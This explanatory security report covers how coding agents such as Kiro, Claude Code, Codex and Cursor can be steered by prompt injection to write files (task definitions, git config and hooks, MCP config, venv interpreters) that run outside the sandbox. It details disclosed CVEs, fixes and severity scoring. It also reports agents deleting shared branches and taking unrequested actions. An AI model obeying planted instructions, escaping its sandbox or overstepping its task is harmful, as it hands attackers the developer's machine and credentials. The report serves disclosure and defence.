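# AI coding agents and files that later run: how broad write permissions allow code insertion, and how the flaws are disclosed and patched

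## How does a coding agent come to write a file that later runs?

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and write files and run commands in a software project. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor and Kiro (Amazon Web Services, or AWS). Some work in a terminal and others in a code editor. A developer describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works through the steps. Other programs later run some of the files it writes, or read them to find out what to run. If the agent can write such a file without approval, a person who can get the agent to read their text may be able to start programs on the developer's computer.

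### From a request to a change on disk

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, gives it a list of tools and carries out the calls it makes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents damage and leak files, describes the cycle. The harness sends the developer's request to the model, which replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness may ask the user to approve the call before executing it. It then returns the result to the model, which issues the next call. A session can run to hundreds of rounds. *Understand tools in AI agents*, part of the manual for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, gives the example of a failing test. The agent searches for the test and the related code, decides on a change, calls an editing tool,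 calls the terminal to rerun the test, and reads the output to see whether it is done.

The model can access the disk only through the harness, an ordinary program that the developer started. On a local machine, the harness runs under the developer's account, with "the same permissions and entitlements as the user", according to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by the NVIDIA team that attacks the company's own AI systems. The operating system can't distinguish a file that the developer saved from one that the agent saved, so any narrower limit has to come from the harness or from a sandbox, which is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a particular process. As VS Code's *Understand AI agents* explains, an agent can also work in a container or in the cloud, where the files and credentials it can reach are those of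 that environment.

Harnesses usually give a coding agent two tools that can write to disk. The file-write tool only creates or changes files. The harness implements this tool itself, so it can check the path before each write and allow the write, refuse it or ask for approval. The shell tool passes a command line to other programs. The harness can inspect the command's text but, as Zhong and colleagues point out, not its effect on the filesystem.

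Vendors tend to treat running shell commands as more dangerous than writing files. According to AWS's *Privacy and security*, for example, Kiro requires approval by default before running any command, but it writes most file changes straight to disk. Even in its "supervised" mode, the user reviews changes after the agent's turn has ended, and rejecting them restores the old files. The exceptions are a few protected paths, which the agent may write to only after explicit approval. VS Code likewise warns that edits can already be on disk when the user reviews them. This is mostly harmless for source code, but riskier for a file that another program acts on as soon as it changes.

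### Where the agent may work, and who gets a say

Most products draw their main boundary around the workspace, the project folder in which the agent may work. Zhong and colleagues compared six products and found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent write anywhere in the project without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot asked first. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Ordinary writes inside the project skip that review, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

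Workspace trust is an older safeguard against a different risk, that of a project downloaded from a stranger containing something that runs when the developer opens it. VS Code (2021) asked developers whether they trusted the people who wrote a folder's contents. If they said yes, the editor would enable its features and, VS Code promised, "we're not going to bug you again". According to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, the current version opens a new folder in Restricted Mode and shows a banner through which the user can grant trust. Until then, the editor disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, workspace settings and extensions.

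VS Code agents do not run in Restricted Mode, so a user who has an agent working in a folder has already trusted the folder and switched on the features that can run its code. The user made that decision about the project as it stood at the time, but it also covers whatever the agent writes there afterwards. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) identifies this pattern of checking an authorisation once and relying on it forever as one of four root causes that recur across the field.

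An approval prompt asks for the user's consent before one particular action, such as running a command or editing a file. That consent can also cover later actions. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes options to approve once, for the rest of the session, or always.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if the user had written it. According to NVIDIA, it can arrive through malicious repositories and pull requests, Git histories, the instruction files that many projects keep for agents, and replies from servers that supply extra tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a model takes in a web page, a tool's output and the user's request as the same kind of token, as Rashidi puts it, so nothing in the architecture marks which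 text is an instruction and which is content. An attacker therefore doesn't need an account on the developer's machine, since it can be enough for the agent to read the attacker's text during an ordinary task.

### The flaw has two halves

For some file p, the flaw exists when both of these hold:

- (a) the agent can write p without approval;
- (b) a program outside the agent's restrictions later runs p or obeys it.

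A build setting that an agent edits takes effect only when another program later uses it. VS Code keeps a project's task definitions in a folder inside the project, and a task can start scripts and other programs. Suppose one task compiles the project, and the developer asks the agent for a useful and harmless change, such as turning on compiler warnings. The agent edits the setting, and the next time the developer builds, the editor starts the compiler with the new option.

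Now suppose the agent writes the same line into the project's meeting notes. It needs no approval, but no program reads the notes for instructions, so the line has no effect unless a person acts on it. Or suppose the editor does apply the settings in the file, but the harness shows the proposed change and waits for approval. The developer then has a chance to notice that the setting names some program other than the compiler. If the editor applies the settings and the harness doesn't wait for approval, anyone who controls the agent's text can choose which program starts.

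If the agent had tried to start the same program through its shell tool, the harness might have asked for approval, or a sandbox might have confined the process. Those checks don't apply when the developer's editor starts a build. The editor is an outside reader, meaning a program that runs or follows instructions in a file the agent wrote but isn't bound by the agent's restrictions. Writing the file therefore has the same effect as running a command, without the checks on commands. NVIDIA observes that even some parts of the agent product itself, such as the commands that start local MCP servers, often run outside the sandbox.

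Read literally, the definition is too broad because it also covers ordinary source code: the agent writes a function, the developer runs the program, and the new code executes with all the developer's privileges. The difference is mostly in what developers expect. They know that source code runs, they choose when to run it, and they can read the changes first. None of this is true of a settings file that a program applies on its own schedule. NVIDIA makes roughly the same distinction. It would let the agent read and write freely in the workspace, except for configuration files, which would be off limits to the agent even if the user were willing to approve the change. It leaves the user to judge bad or manipulated output from the tools. The distinction is a convention rather than a sharp boundary, and build scripts don't fit clearly on either side.

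Execution-sensitive files are files whose contents a program will run as code or read as configuration that starts code. The term follows NIST, the US standards agency, whose vulnerability database uses the phrase "execution-sensitive paths" in its entry on a flaw of this kind in Kiro.

### Why vendors leave writes open

The simplest reason coding agents can write files is that they would be of little use if they couldn't change the project. An agent can ask before each change, as Claude Code used to do by default, but then, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the developer can't start a large task and walk away.

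The other reason is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requests are presumably harmless, though the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

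This result calls for some caution because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose, the dangerous prompt was for a command rather than a file edit, and Anthropic published the result while announcing a replacement for manual prompts. Still, it broadly agrees with what Zhong and colleagues found in 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt left out what the action would do.

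These reasons support showing fewer prompts, but they are much weaker support for showing none when an agent changes execution-sensitive files, which a developer rarely needs it to do. Anthropic also justifies allowing project writes on the grounds that the user can review them in version control, the system (usually Git) that records a project's changes. That is reasonable for source files, but a program outside the agent may read a file and act on it before anyone reviews the change. The record can also be incomplete, because, as Zhong and colleagues note, Git skips files the user has told it to ignore and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can overwrite.

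### The official name for the weakness

Security bulletins classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of weakness types. GCVE's *Kiro IDE Insufficient File Write Restrictions to Execution-Sensitive Paths* (2026), a copy of the public record for the Kiro flaw, lists the flaw under CWE-732, "Incorrect Permission Assignment for Critical Resource". MITRE's *CWE-732* says a product has this weakness when it sets permissions for a security-critical resource that let "unintended actors" read or modify it. MITRE adds that this is especially dangerous when the resource relates to program configuration or execution, as execution-sensitive files do.

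MITRE's entry identifies roughly where the fault lies in the agent's case, but it explains little about the mechanism. Its examples are mostly traditional, such as a program that creates a file which every account on the machine can write to. With an agent, the permissions on the file can be entirely normal, because the developer owns it and the harness runs as the developer. The faulty permission is the harness's own rule about what its file-write tool may touch, and the unintended actor is whoever wrote the text that steered the model. MITRE rates making configuration files writable only by the software's administrator as a highly effective remedy, but this does nothing if the agent runs under that administrator's account. MITRE also classes the entry as very abstract and asks for careful review before anyone applies it to a particular flaw.

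### Who or what causes the bad write

Security bulletins deal with cases caused by an outside attacker's text, because such text gives a stranger a way onto the machine. In the public record, wrong actions by the model are a more common cause. Zhong and colleagues attributed 130 of their 290 reports at least partly to the model taking a wrong action, and 21 to prompt injection. These counts cover lost, damaged and leaked files of every sort, not only files that later run. They also come largely from complaints on GitHub, and a developer whose files have vanished is more likely to complain than one whose credentials have leaked unnoticed. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how the two causes compare for execution-sensitive files.

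An agent can also damage such a file by mistake, with no attacker involved. In one of the reports, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with every server configuration and access token in it.

A careless request is harder to distinguish from a mistake, since the agent is doing roughly what the user asked. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A request to get the build working by any means could just as easily lead the agent to change the editor's settings. The wording of the request seems to matter a great deal. Rashidi reports a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was authorized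 to do, and in 17.1% when it didn't.

A rule that blocks the write applies whether the cause is a planted instruction, a vague request or an honest error, while training a model to resist planted instructions addresses only the first.

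## Which files end up being run, by what program and when?

A rule that stops an agent from writing execution-sensitive files needs a list of those files, and a file's format is a poor guide to whether it belongs on the list. Some are scripts, others are settings files in which one option holds a command, and one is a program that most developers never look at. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of test attacks, notes that an attacker can use such files to run code even through an agent that has no shell tool.

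### The catalogue

The table lists the main kinds of file, roughly in order of how soon an outside program acts on them. A virtual environment is a project's private copy of Python and its libraries. A hook is a command set to run automatically when an event occurs. In continuous integration (CI), a server builds and tests each change.

| File | Outside reader | Trigger | Privileges | Does the effect persist? |
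|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git configuration inside a repository | Git, often started in the background by an agent or editor | The next check for changed files, often within seconds | The user's | Yes, in that copy of the repository |
| MCP configuration | The agent product | A reload, or the next time the agent opens the project | The user's, often outside the sandbox | Yes, and it travels with the repository if someone commits it |
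| Agent hooks | The harness | An event such as a session start or a submitted prompt | The user's, often outside the sandbox | Yes, and they travel if committed |
| Editor task definitions | The editor | Opening the folder, if the task is set to do so; otherwise when the developer runs the task | The user's | Yes, and they travel if committed |
| Python interpreter in a virtual environment | The editor's Python extension | Opening the workspace | The user's | Until someone rebuilds the environment |
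| Shell startup files | The shell | The next terminal | The user's | Yes, in every project |
| Git hooks | Git | The next commit or other Git event | The user's | Yes, in that copy of the repository |
| Package and build scripts | The package manager, build tool or test runner | The next install, build or test | The user's, or the sandbox's if the agent runs them there | Yes, and they travel if committed |
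| CI workflows | The build server | The next push or other event | The server's, which can include the right to deploy | Until someone reverts the change |

Shell startup files are in the user's home directory, so an agent confined to its workspace can't reach them unless the confinement fails. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607* (a CVE number is the public identifier of a vulnerability), Claude Code versions from 2.1.38 until 2.1.163 mishandled worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. This let an attacker overwrite files in the home directory, including a shell startup file, and so run code outside the sandbox. The victim had to clone a repository containing planted instructions and run Claude Code on it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50548* describes a similar flaw in Cursor before version 3.0. An agent could write outside the workspace and overwrite Cursor's own helper program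 for applying the sandbox, after which later commands ran without one.

A Python virtual environment usually sits inside the workspace, where the agent may write freely. According to *CVE-2026-73217* (NVD, 2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, an agent in Cursor's sandboxed mode on macOS could replace the environment's interpreter, which Microsoft's Python extension then ran outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 3.1.2. The developer didn't have to run any Python to trigger the flaw. Lisichkin's *the sandbox let me edit a venv and something else ran it* (2026) explains that the extension comes with Cursor and, when a workspace is opened, runs every interpreter it finds to learn its version. Lisichkin attributes the flaw to the sandbox treating everything in the workspace as inert.

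Hooks exist to run commands, so an attacker who can write to one needs to do little else to get code run. Techzine reports that the security firm Pillar Security used a hook configuration file to run commands outside Cursor's sandbox, which Cursor fixed in version 3.0.0. Git's own hooks can be misused without any bug. Many tools that run several agents in parallel give each one a worktree, and Chaplinsky (2026), in *Git worktrees are not an isolation boundary for coding agents*, points out that a worktree shares its hooks with the main repository. An agent working in a worktree can therefore install a hook that runs when the developer next commits in the main repository.

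An MCP configuration file contains the commands that start local MCP servers, which are programs on the developer's machine. The file is easy to underestimate because it looks like a list of services. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories that contained at least two kinds of agent component, and found MCP configuration in 1,063 and hooks or settings files in 533. The repositories came partly from lists and topic tags for agent tools, so these files are probably much less common in ordinary projects. Of the setups with MCP configuration, 24.5% named at least one server package without pinning it to a version, so the program that starts can change while the file stays the same.

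Some files need protection even though writing to them doesn't cause anything to run. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote machine, and its authorized_keys file lists the keys that can be used to log in to an account. An attacker who adds a key can log in later if the machine accepts SSH connections and the attacker can reach it, which is more likely with a remote development server than a laptop. This can be as bad as code execution, but a defender would look for it in the login records rather than among the running programs. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker can change addresses in the user's Git and download settings to redirect sensitive data. Changing settings to remove approval prompts also runs nothing by itself.

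Agents also follow instructions in files of their own, such as instruction files, skills (packaged instructions for a particular task) and memory files, which carry notes between sessions. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how 12 harnesses assemble the text given to the model. It distinguishes sources that apply to one session, one project, or everything the user does. Text from a web page disappears when the session ends, but if it gets the agent to copy it into a memory file in the home directory, the harness will load it in every later session, including sessions on other projects. The paper demonstrates attacks of this general kind on all 12 harnesses. The agent reads these files under its own restrictions, so the result is a recurring prompt injection, which leads to code execution only if the agent can also run a command or write one of the files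 in the table.

### The delay between the write and the run

If the outside program that reads the file is already running, the change can take effect almost immediately. Agents and editors call Git in the background to track changed files, and some products reload their settings as soon as the settings file changes. In these cases, only a check before the write can help, because restoring the old file doesn't undo what the program has already done.

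Other files take effect only after a restart or when someone opens the folder. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) describes a flaw that let Codex change its own configuration without approval. The change took effect only when Codex later loaded the file. Shell startup files run when the developer next opens a terminal, which may be an hour later and for a different project. Build scripts run during a build, Git hooks run on a commit, and a CI workflow runs after somebody pushes the change to the server.

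A longer delay gives people more time to notice a change, but only if it appears in something they read. Developers mostly review an agent's work as a list of differences that Git produces. Git doesn't track its own configuration or hooks, projects normally exclude virtual environments, and shell startup files are outside the project, so changes to these files don't appear in the list. Changes to CI workflows and build scripts do appear, and many teams have a second person read them before they take effect on the main branch. These are the easiest entries in the table to review, although a developer who builds locally before committing can still run a bad build script before anyone reviews it. Git also shows changes to MCP configuration, agent hooks and editor tasks if the project tracks them, but a program on the developer's machine may act on these files well before anyone commits.

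When the terminal runs a shell startup file, the agent that edited it may have exited days earlier. Someone watching only the agent's session would see the edit but not its effect. Many tasks in *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025), a benchmark of attacks through command-line agents, plant something that acts only under a particular condition. To score them, the benchmark creates that condition in a separate session and checks what happens. A test that stopped when the agent finished its task would count those attacks as failures.

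A malicious hook configuration committed to a repository can also affect everyone who clones it, according to NVIDIA. Cleaning the first developer's machine doesn't remove the configuration from their copies.

### When nobody writes anything: the GitSpawn flaws

Some outside programs that read files are dangerous even if the agent never writes a file. In September 2026, the security firm Manifold Security published eight flaws, under the name GitSpawn, in seven command-line coding agents: Claude Code (with two flaws), Codex, Cursor, goose, Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code. Four of the eight were unpatched at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

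Every Git repository contains a folder of Git's own records, including a configuration file that applies only to that copy. One option in this file, meant to make Git faster on large projects, holds a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. When a coding agent starts, its harness typically runs Git to get the current branch and the list of changed files. If an attacker has set this option to a command of their own, Git runs that command with the user's privileges, outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt.

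The model plays no part in this, so training it to resist planted instructions makes no difference. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user had accepted the workspace trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build it ran on the first keystroke. The flaw in goose was in its code-review command, where the attacker's command ran before goose contacted a model and outside its tool-permission system, according to Debian Security Tracker's *CVE-2026-72718*.

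The attack doesn't work through an ordinary clone, which is how most developers get most of their code. An ordinary clone doesn't copy the source repository's local configuration, according to OpenAI's description of the Codex flaw in Debian Security Tracker's *CVE-2026-19592*. The victim has to receive the repository as files, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. However, *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) points out that a client's archive or a colleague's folder is just the kind of thing people hand to an agent.

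Of the flaw's two halves, GitSpawn involves only the faulty reader (b), not an unapproved write (a). The attacker prepared the file before the agent started, so blocking the agent's writes wouldn't have helped. The two halves can also combine. Cloning a repository doesn't copy the attacker's configuration, but an agent that is allowed to write to Git's folder can add an equivalent one after the clone, and the same background call would then run it.

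The behaviour was well known. VS Code had fixed its own version of the problem in 2021 by not running Git in a folder until the user trusts it. Justin Steven's 2022 advisory, *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, warned that programs other than those it named were probably vulnerable too. Git added a safeguard the same year, but grith, a company that sells a security product for coding agents, found in its own test that the safeguard doesn't cover repositories delivered as files.

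In Claude Code, the problem has returned after being fixed. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, written for the security firm Sonar, Nizry reports that version 2.0.34 stopped making one dangerous Git call before the trust question. Version 2.0.50 still made several others, one of which could start an attacker's program through a different Git option. Nizry also found that Claude Code applied some project settings, including hooks, too early. Anthropic fixed these problems in version 2.0.71. Manifold later found the original behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026. Anthropic had fixed that by version 2.1.196, but on September 1 Manifold could still run a command through a cloud review feature.

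According to Paddo, Anthropic removes dangerous options at each place where Claude Code calls Git, while VS Code doesn't run Git until the user trusts the folder. With Anthropic's approach, every new feature that calls Git has to repeat the precaution. Paddo inferred this from the published findings and didn't examine Anthropic's code, but it fits the sequence of events. Paddo also tried the original attack on Claude Code version 2.1.259, in a non-interactive mode, and it failed.

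OpenAI's fixes followed a similar course. On the same day as the GitSpawn post, OpenAI published separate records for three ways in which Codex trusted a repository's Git configuration. One covers the performance option, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) covers a setting that specifies where Git finds its hooks, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers filters, which are programs that Git uses to convert files. In November, *ParseGap* (2026) reported that a later release of Codex, when it called Git at start-up, still ran an untrusted repository's filter outside the sandbox.

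An ordinary clone isn't always safe either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor's command-line agent ran a set-up command from a file tracked in the repository when the user asked for a new worktree. The command ran before the trust question, and outside the sandbox even if the user had switched the sandbox on. Within three days of Manifold's report, Cursor changed the command to run only after the trust question, but Manifold said in August that it still ran outside the sandbox. Claude Code had a related fault in how it recognised trusted folders. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), a repository could be made to look like part of a folder the user had already trusted, and its hooks then ran immediately.

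### After trust, before the first prompt

Most of these flaws would have been prevented if the agents had waited for the user to trust the folder before doing anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what can still happen after the user trusts the folder but before they make their first request.

Codex has a second check for hooks. It stores a fingerprint of each hook's definition and won't run a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Datadog's researchers therefore looked for a way to run code without a hook, and found one in MCP configuration. Codex started the local server named in the project's configuration file as soon as it opened the trusted project, without a request from the user or the model. The hook check also misses changes to any script that a hook's definition calls, because the fingerprint covers only the definition.

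In Claude Code, the researchers used a project setting that changes environment variables, the named values that a program passes to every program it starts. One of these variables determines where the system looks for programs. By changing it, a project could make Claude Code's own background Git calls run a file from the repository instead of Git. The file could then pass the call on to the real Git, so the session continued normally. No approval prompt appeared in either product.

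Anthropic doesn't regard this kind of behaviour as a flaw. When Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported that trusted projects could run code in Claude Code, Anthropic replied that a user who trusts a folder has consented to its whole configuration. This view isn't unusual, since Adversa AI saw the same behaviour in the command-line agents of Cursor, Google and GitHub. It is also reasonable for files that the user can inspect before deciding whether to trust the folder, although Datadog notes that a reviewer would have to find every hiding place and an attacker needs only one. The argument is much weaker for a file that the agent writes afterwards, because the user couldn't have inspected it when giving consent. On a build server, there may be no one to ask for consent, as Adversa AI's second demonstration shows.

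### Ordinary code also runs

Datadog's second finding involves a file that most people would leave out of the table. An ordinary program in the repository became execution-sensitive because a setting elsewhere changed where the system looked for Git. Other environment values affect other programs, and any program can be written to use a value in a way that leads it to run code. Datadog therefore concludes that a list of forbidden names will always be incomplete.

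The same is true of source code. NVIDIA observes that coding agents constantly need to run tests and install packages, and that these commands amount to running arbitrary code if an attacker has influenced what they act on. It advises letting agents write only to locations from which nothing executes. This advice can't apply to most of a coding agent's workspace, because the agent mainly produces code for somebody to run, though it could work for an assistant that drafts documents.

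Developers think of package managers as tools for fetching code, but many also run it. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which a plugin for Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, ran before Claude Code's trust question appeared. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated an attack using a repository that contained no obviously malicious code, so a reviewer who checked every file against the table might have found nothing wrong. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, Claude Code followed what looked like routine set-up steps and ended up fetching and running a program from elsewhere.

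A CI workflow may contain one line that calls a deployment tool, which then reads other files that determine what it deploys. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, took 20 public repositories, chose one approved file in each (mostly a CI workflow) and traced the other files that its run would read. The totals ranged from 2 to 44 files per case. In the repositories' histories, 542 commits changed at least one of these files, and 296 of them (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. Hossen picked the cases because they call on other files, so the percentage doesn't describe repositories in general, but it does show that protecting the workflow file alone can leave much of what the workflow does open to change.

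Even compiling the list for one task is hard. Hossen checked 30 draft lists by hand, left only 8 unchanged and dropped 7 that could not be completed. Codex and Claude Code covered every file on the checked list in 59 of 62 runs, but they named up to five different sets of files for the same task, and in two runs they left out every file that defined the deployment. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source that a program can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of what it reads. This is possible when the tool keeps such a record, but an ordinary program can decide which files to load while it is running, and then no list made beforehand is certain to be complete.

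## How did the flaw work in Kiro, and how was it fixed?

Kiro is AWS's code editor with a built-in coding agent. AWS developed it from VS Code and kept that editor's task definitions, project settings and workspace trust. Within seven months of Kiro's release in July 2025, three groups of researchers told AWS that the agent could write files that can cause code to run without asking for approval, and each group reported different files. AWS changed Kiro after every report but issued a CVE number for only one, CVE-2026-10591. In that case, a planted instruction led the agent to write a task that the editor later ran.

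### How outside text became a running command

The security company Cymulate reported this flaw to AWS on 2 February 2026. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, by three Cymulate researchers (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026), describes how the attack worked.

The attack starts when the agent reads text that the attacker controls, such as a project's README file, a comment in its code, or a documentation page that the agent finds through a web search. In that text, the attacker asks for a particular task definition. No check recognises the request as the attacker's rather than the developer's, and nobody knows how to build a reliable one. Kiro does normally prompt the developer for approval before it fetches an unfamiliar web address, according to *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026), an account of another flaw in the editor. But a developer who approves is agreeing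 only to let the agent read the page, and text already in the project needs no fetch.

The model then calls the file-write tool to create or change tasks.json, the file in the project's .vscode folder that defines the editor's tasks. Kiro carried out the write without asking, because its tool treated the editor's configuration like any other file in the project. AWS later added a check requiring approval for such writes. This check is much easier to build than one that detects planted text, because it depends only on the file's path. Kalendarov and colleagues point out that VS Code already required approval before its own agent changed a project's configuration. Kiro had kept VS Code's automatic tasks but lacked that restriction.

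A task definition can specify that the task should start when the folder opens. The next time the developer opened the folder, Kiro ran the attacker's command with the developer's full privileges and no warning. The editor didn't check whether the file had changed since the developer trusted the folder, or which program had changed it. A required review of new or changed tasks, like the one Codex has for hooks, would have interrupted the attack even after the malicious task had been written. The same task could also start in another editor based on VS Code.

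### Why the trust decision did not help

Kiro required developers to trust a folder before it would run anything in it, but they made that decision before the agent wrote the bad file. Kalendarov and colleagues found that once a developer had trusted a folder, changes to the .vscode folder inside it triggered no further alerts, even when the agent made them.

Fishbein notes that trusted workspaces also used Autopilot by default, a mode in which Kiro's agent makes changes without waiting for the developer. Trusting a folder therefore let the editor run the project's tasks and, by default, let the agent rewrite them. Each permission is defensible alone, but together they made the flaw possible.

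### The bulletin and the fix

AWS described the flaw publicly on 2 June 2026 in bulletin 2026-037-AWS. In AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), the company attributes it to "insufficient access control restrictions in the file write tool", which might let remote attackers without any login run commands on the developer's machine. The bulletin and the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), give these details:

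- Affected versions: Kiro IDE before 0.11
- Fixed version: 0.11
- Workaround: none
- Severity: 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.6 under CVSS 4.0, both "high"
- Weakness type: CWE-732
- Credit: Cymulate

Since version 0.11, Kiro has asked for explicit approval before its agent changes execution-sensitive paths such as the tasks file, according to Kalendarov and colleagues. AWS also revised its documentation to explain the security model. The approval step deals with the unapproved write, but neither AWS nor Cymulate mentions any change to how the editor runs tasks. A malicious task that reached a trusted folder by another route, such as a colleague's commit, would presumably still start when the developer opened the folder.

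The bulletin doesn't give a release date for 0.11, but other AWS material places it in March 2026. Kiro's release notes, *MCP Registry Governance, Model Governance, and Document Attachments*, list the three features in the title. Ueno (2026), an AWS manager in Japan, dates all three to 11 March in *Kiro Meetup #7 Kiro アップデート (2025/12/15〜2026/3/20)*. *Enterprise governance*, a post by Kiro team members Yanchuleff, Rao and Satpati, ties two of the features to build 0.11.28, and the index of Kiro's blog dates that post to 12 March.

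Version 0.11 came out 37 days after Cymulate's report, and the bulletin followed 83 days later. The release notes describe the new features but don't mention the file-write problem, so they gave developers no reason to treat the update as urgent. AWS didn't reserve the CVE number until 1 June, the day before it published the bulletin. Cymulate had already published its research by then.

The public record was also partly wrong at first. Its description gave the affected versions correctly, but in the June version that GCVE reproduces, the field meant for automated tools listed every version below 11 instead of below 0.11. A scanner that relied on this field would have flagged every release of Kiro, including the fixed ones, but wouldn't have missed a vulnerable installation. AWS corrected the field on 20 October, after 140 days.

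### When the bad file comes with the project

In the Kiro flaw CVE-2026-4295, the attacker supplies the dangerous file directly. AWS published the flaw on 17 March 2026 in *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE*. In versions before 0.8.0, a malicious project could run code as soon as a developer opened its folder. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-4295* adds that the project's files bypassed workspace trust.

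In CVE-2026-4295, the agent wrote nothing, so restricting the file-write tool would not have helped. Workspace trust was the right safeguard, but it failed. In CVE-2026-10591, workspace trust worked as designed and had no bearing on the attack. AWS put the two flaws in different categories, and NIST's record shows that it listed CVE-2026-4295 under CWE-829, which covers including functionality from an untrusted source.

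The difference probably also explains why AWS offered a workaround for only one of the flaws. It told users who couldn't upgrade immediately to avoid opening untrusted project folders in Kiro. That would have been poor protection against CVE-2026-10591, because the bad file could appear in the developer's own project. Although AWS offered no workaround for that flaw, Kalendarov and colleagues suggest that users of such tools block access to the sensitive folders by hand.

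### What the severity score assumes

CVSS scores come from fixed questions about a flaw. The table lists AWS's answers for CVE-2026-10591.

| Component | AWS's answer | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker's text can reach the agent over the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker can expect the attack to work repeatedly |
| Attack requirements (4.0 only) | None | An ordinary installation is exposed |
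| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User interaction | Required (3.1), active (4.0) | The developer has to do something, such as open the folder |
| Scope (3.1 only) | Unchanged | The damage stays within what the developer's account controls |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | High | The attacker can read, change or destroy what the developer can |
| Effect on other systems (4.0 only) | None | No harm to other machines counts |

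In version 3.1, each answer has a numerical weight. When the scope is unchanged, the score is the sum of an exploitability part and an impact part, rounded up to one decimal place. For this flaw:

- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84
- impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

The four weights in the first line are for attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction, in that order. The 0.56 in the second line is the weight for a high impact and applies three times. The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

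If the attack needed no action from the developer, the fourth weight would rise to 0.85 and the score to 9.8, which counts as critical. AWS's answer fits better than "zero-click", Cymulate's term for this sort of attack, because the developer has to give the agent a task that brings it to the attacker's text and later has to reopen the folder. Both are ordinary things to do, and by "zero-click" Cymulate presumably means that the developer doesn't have to approve the write or the command.

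Rating the attack vector as "network" rather than "local" adds a full point to the score of CVE-2026-10591. CVE-2026-4295 scores 7.8, and according to Enginsight, AWS gave it the same CVSS 3.1 ratings except for a local attack vector. The distinction is partly a convention, because CVSS treats a file that the victim opens on their own machine as a local attack, even though a malicious project usually comes from the internet too. "Network" fits an instruction planted on a web page that Kiro fetches itself better than one planted in a downloaded README.

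The low complexity rating is the most doubtful, because the attack depends on a model following instructions in the text. Fishbein's attack on a different file in Kiro worked within one or two attempts, but the test request told Kiro to fetch a page and follow its instructions, which makes success more likely than a request to summarise the page would. For a similar Kiro flaw published in September 2026, vuln.today's *Kiro Ide* cites an independent assessment that rated the complexity as high. With a high complexity rating, CVE-2026-10591 would score 7.5, still in the "high" range.

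The score may also be too low for some developers. Version 4.0 can account for harm to other systems, but AWS entered none. Fishbein points out that an attacker with a developer's privileges could steal credentials and reach internal systems the developer has access to. That would be a much larger loss for someone who administers a company's cloud accounts than for a student with one project on a laptop.

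### Two other reports of the same kind

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, had reported similar flaws in Kiro the year before. The security companies Intezer and Kodem reported another one nine days after Cymulate.

| | Rehberger | Cymulate | Intezer and Kodem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 15 July 2025 | 2 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 |
| File the agent could write | Project settings; project MCP configuration | Project task definitions | MCP configuration in the home folder |
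| When code could run | When the agent next ran a command; on saving the MCP file | On next opening the folder | When Kiro reloaded the file |
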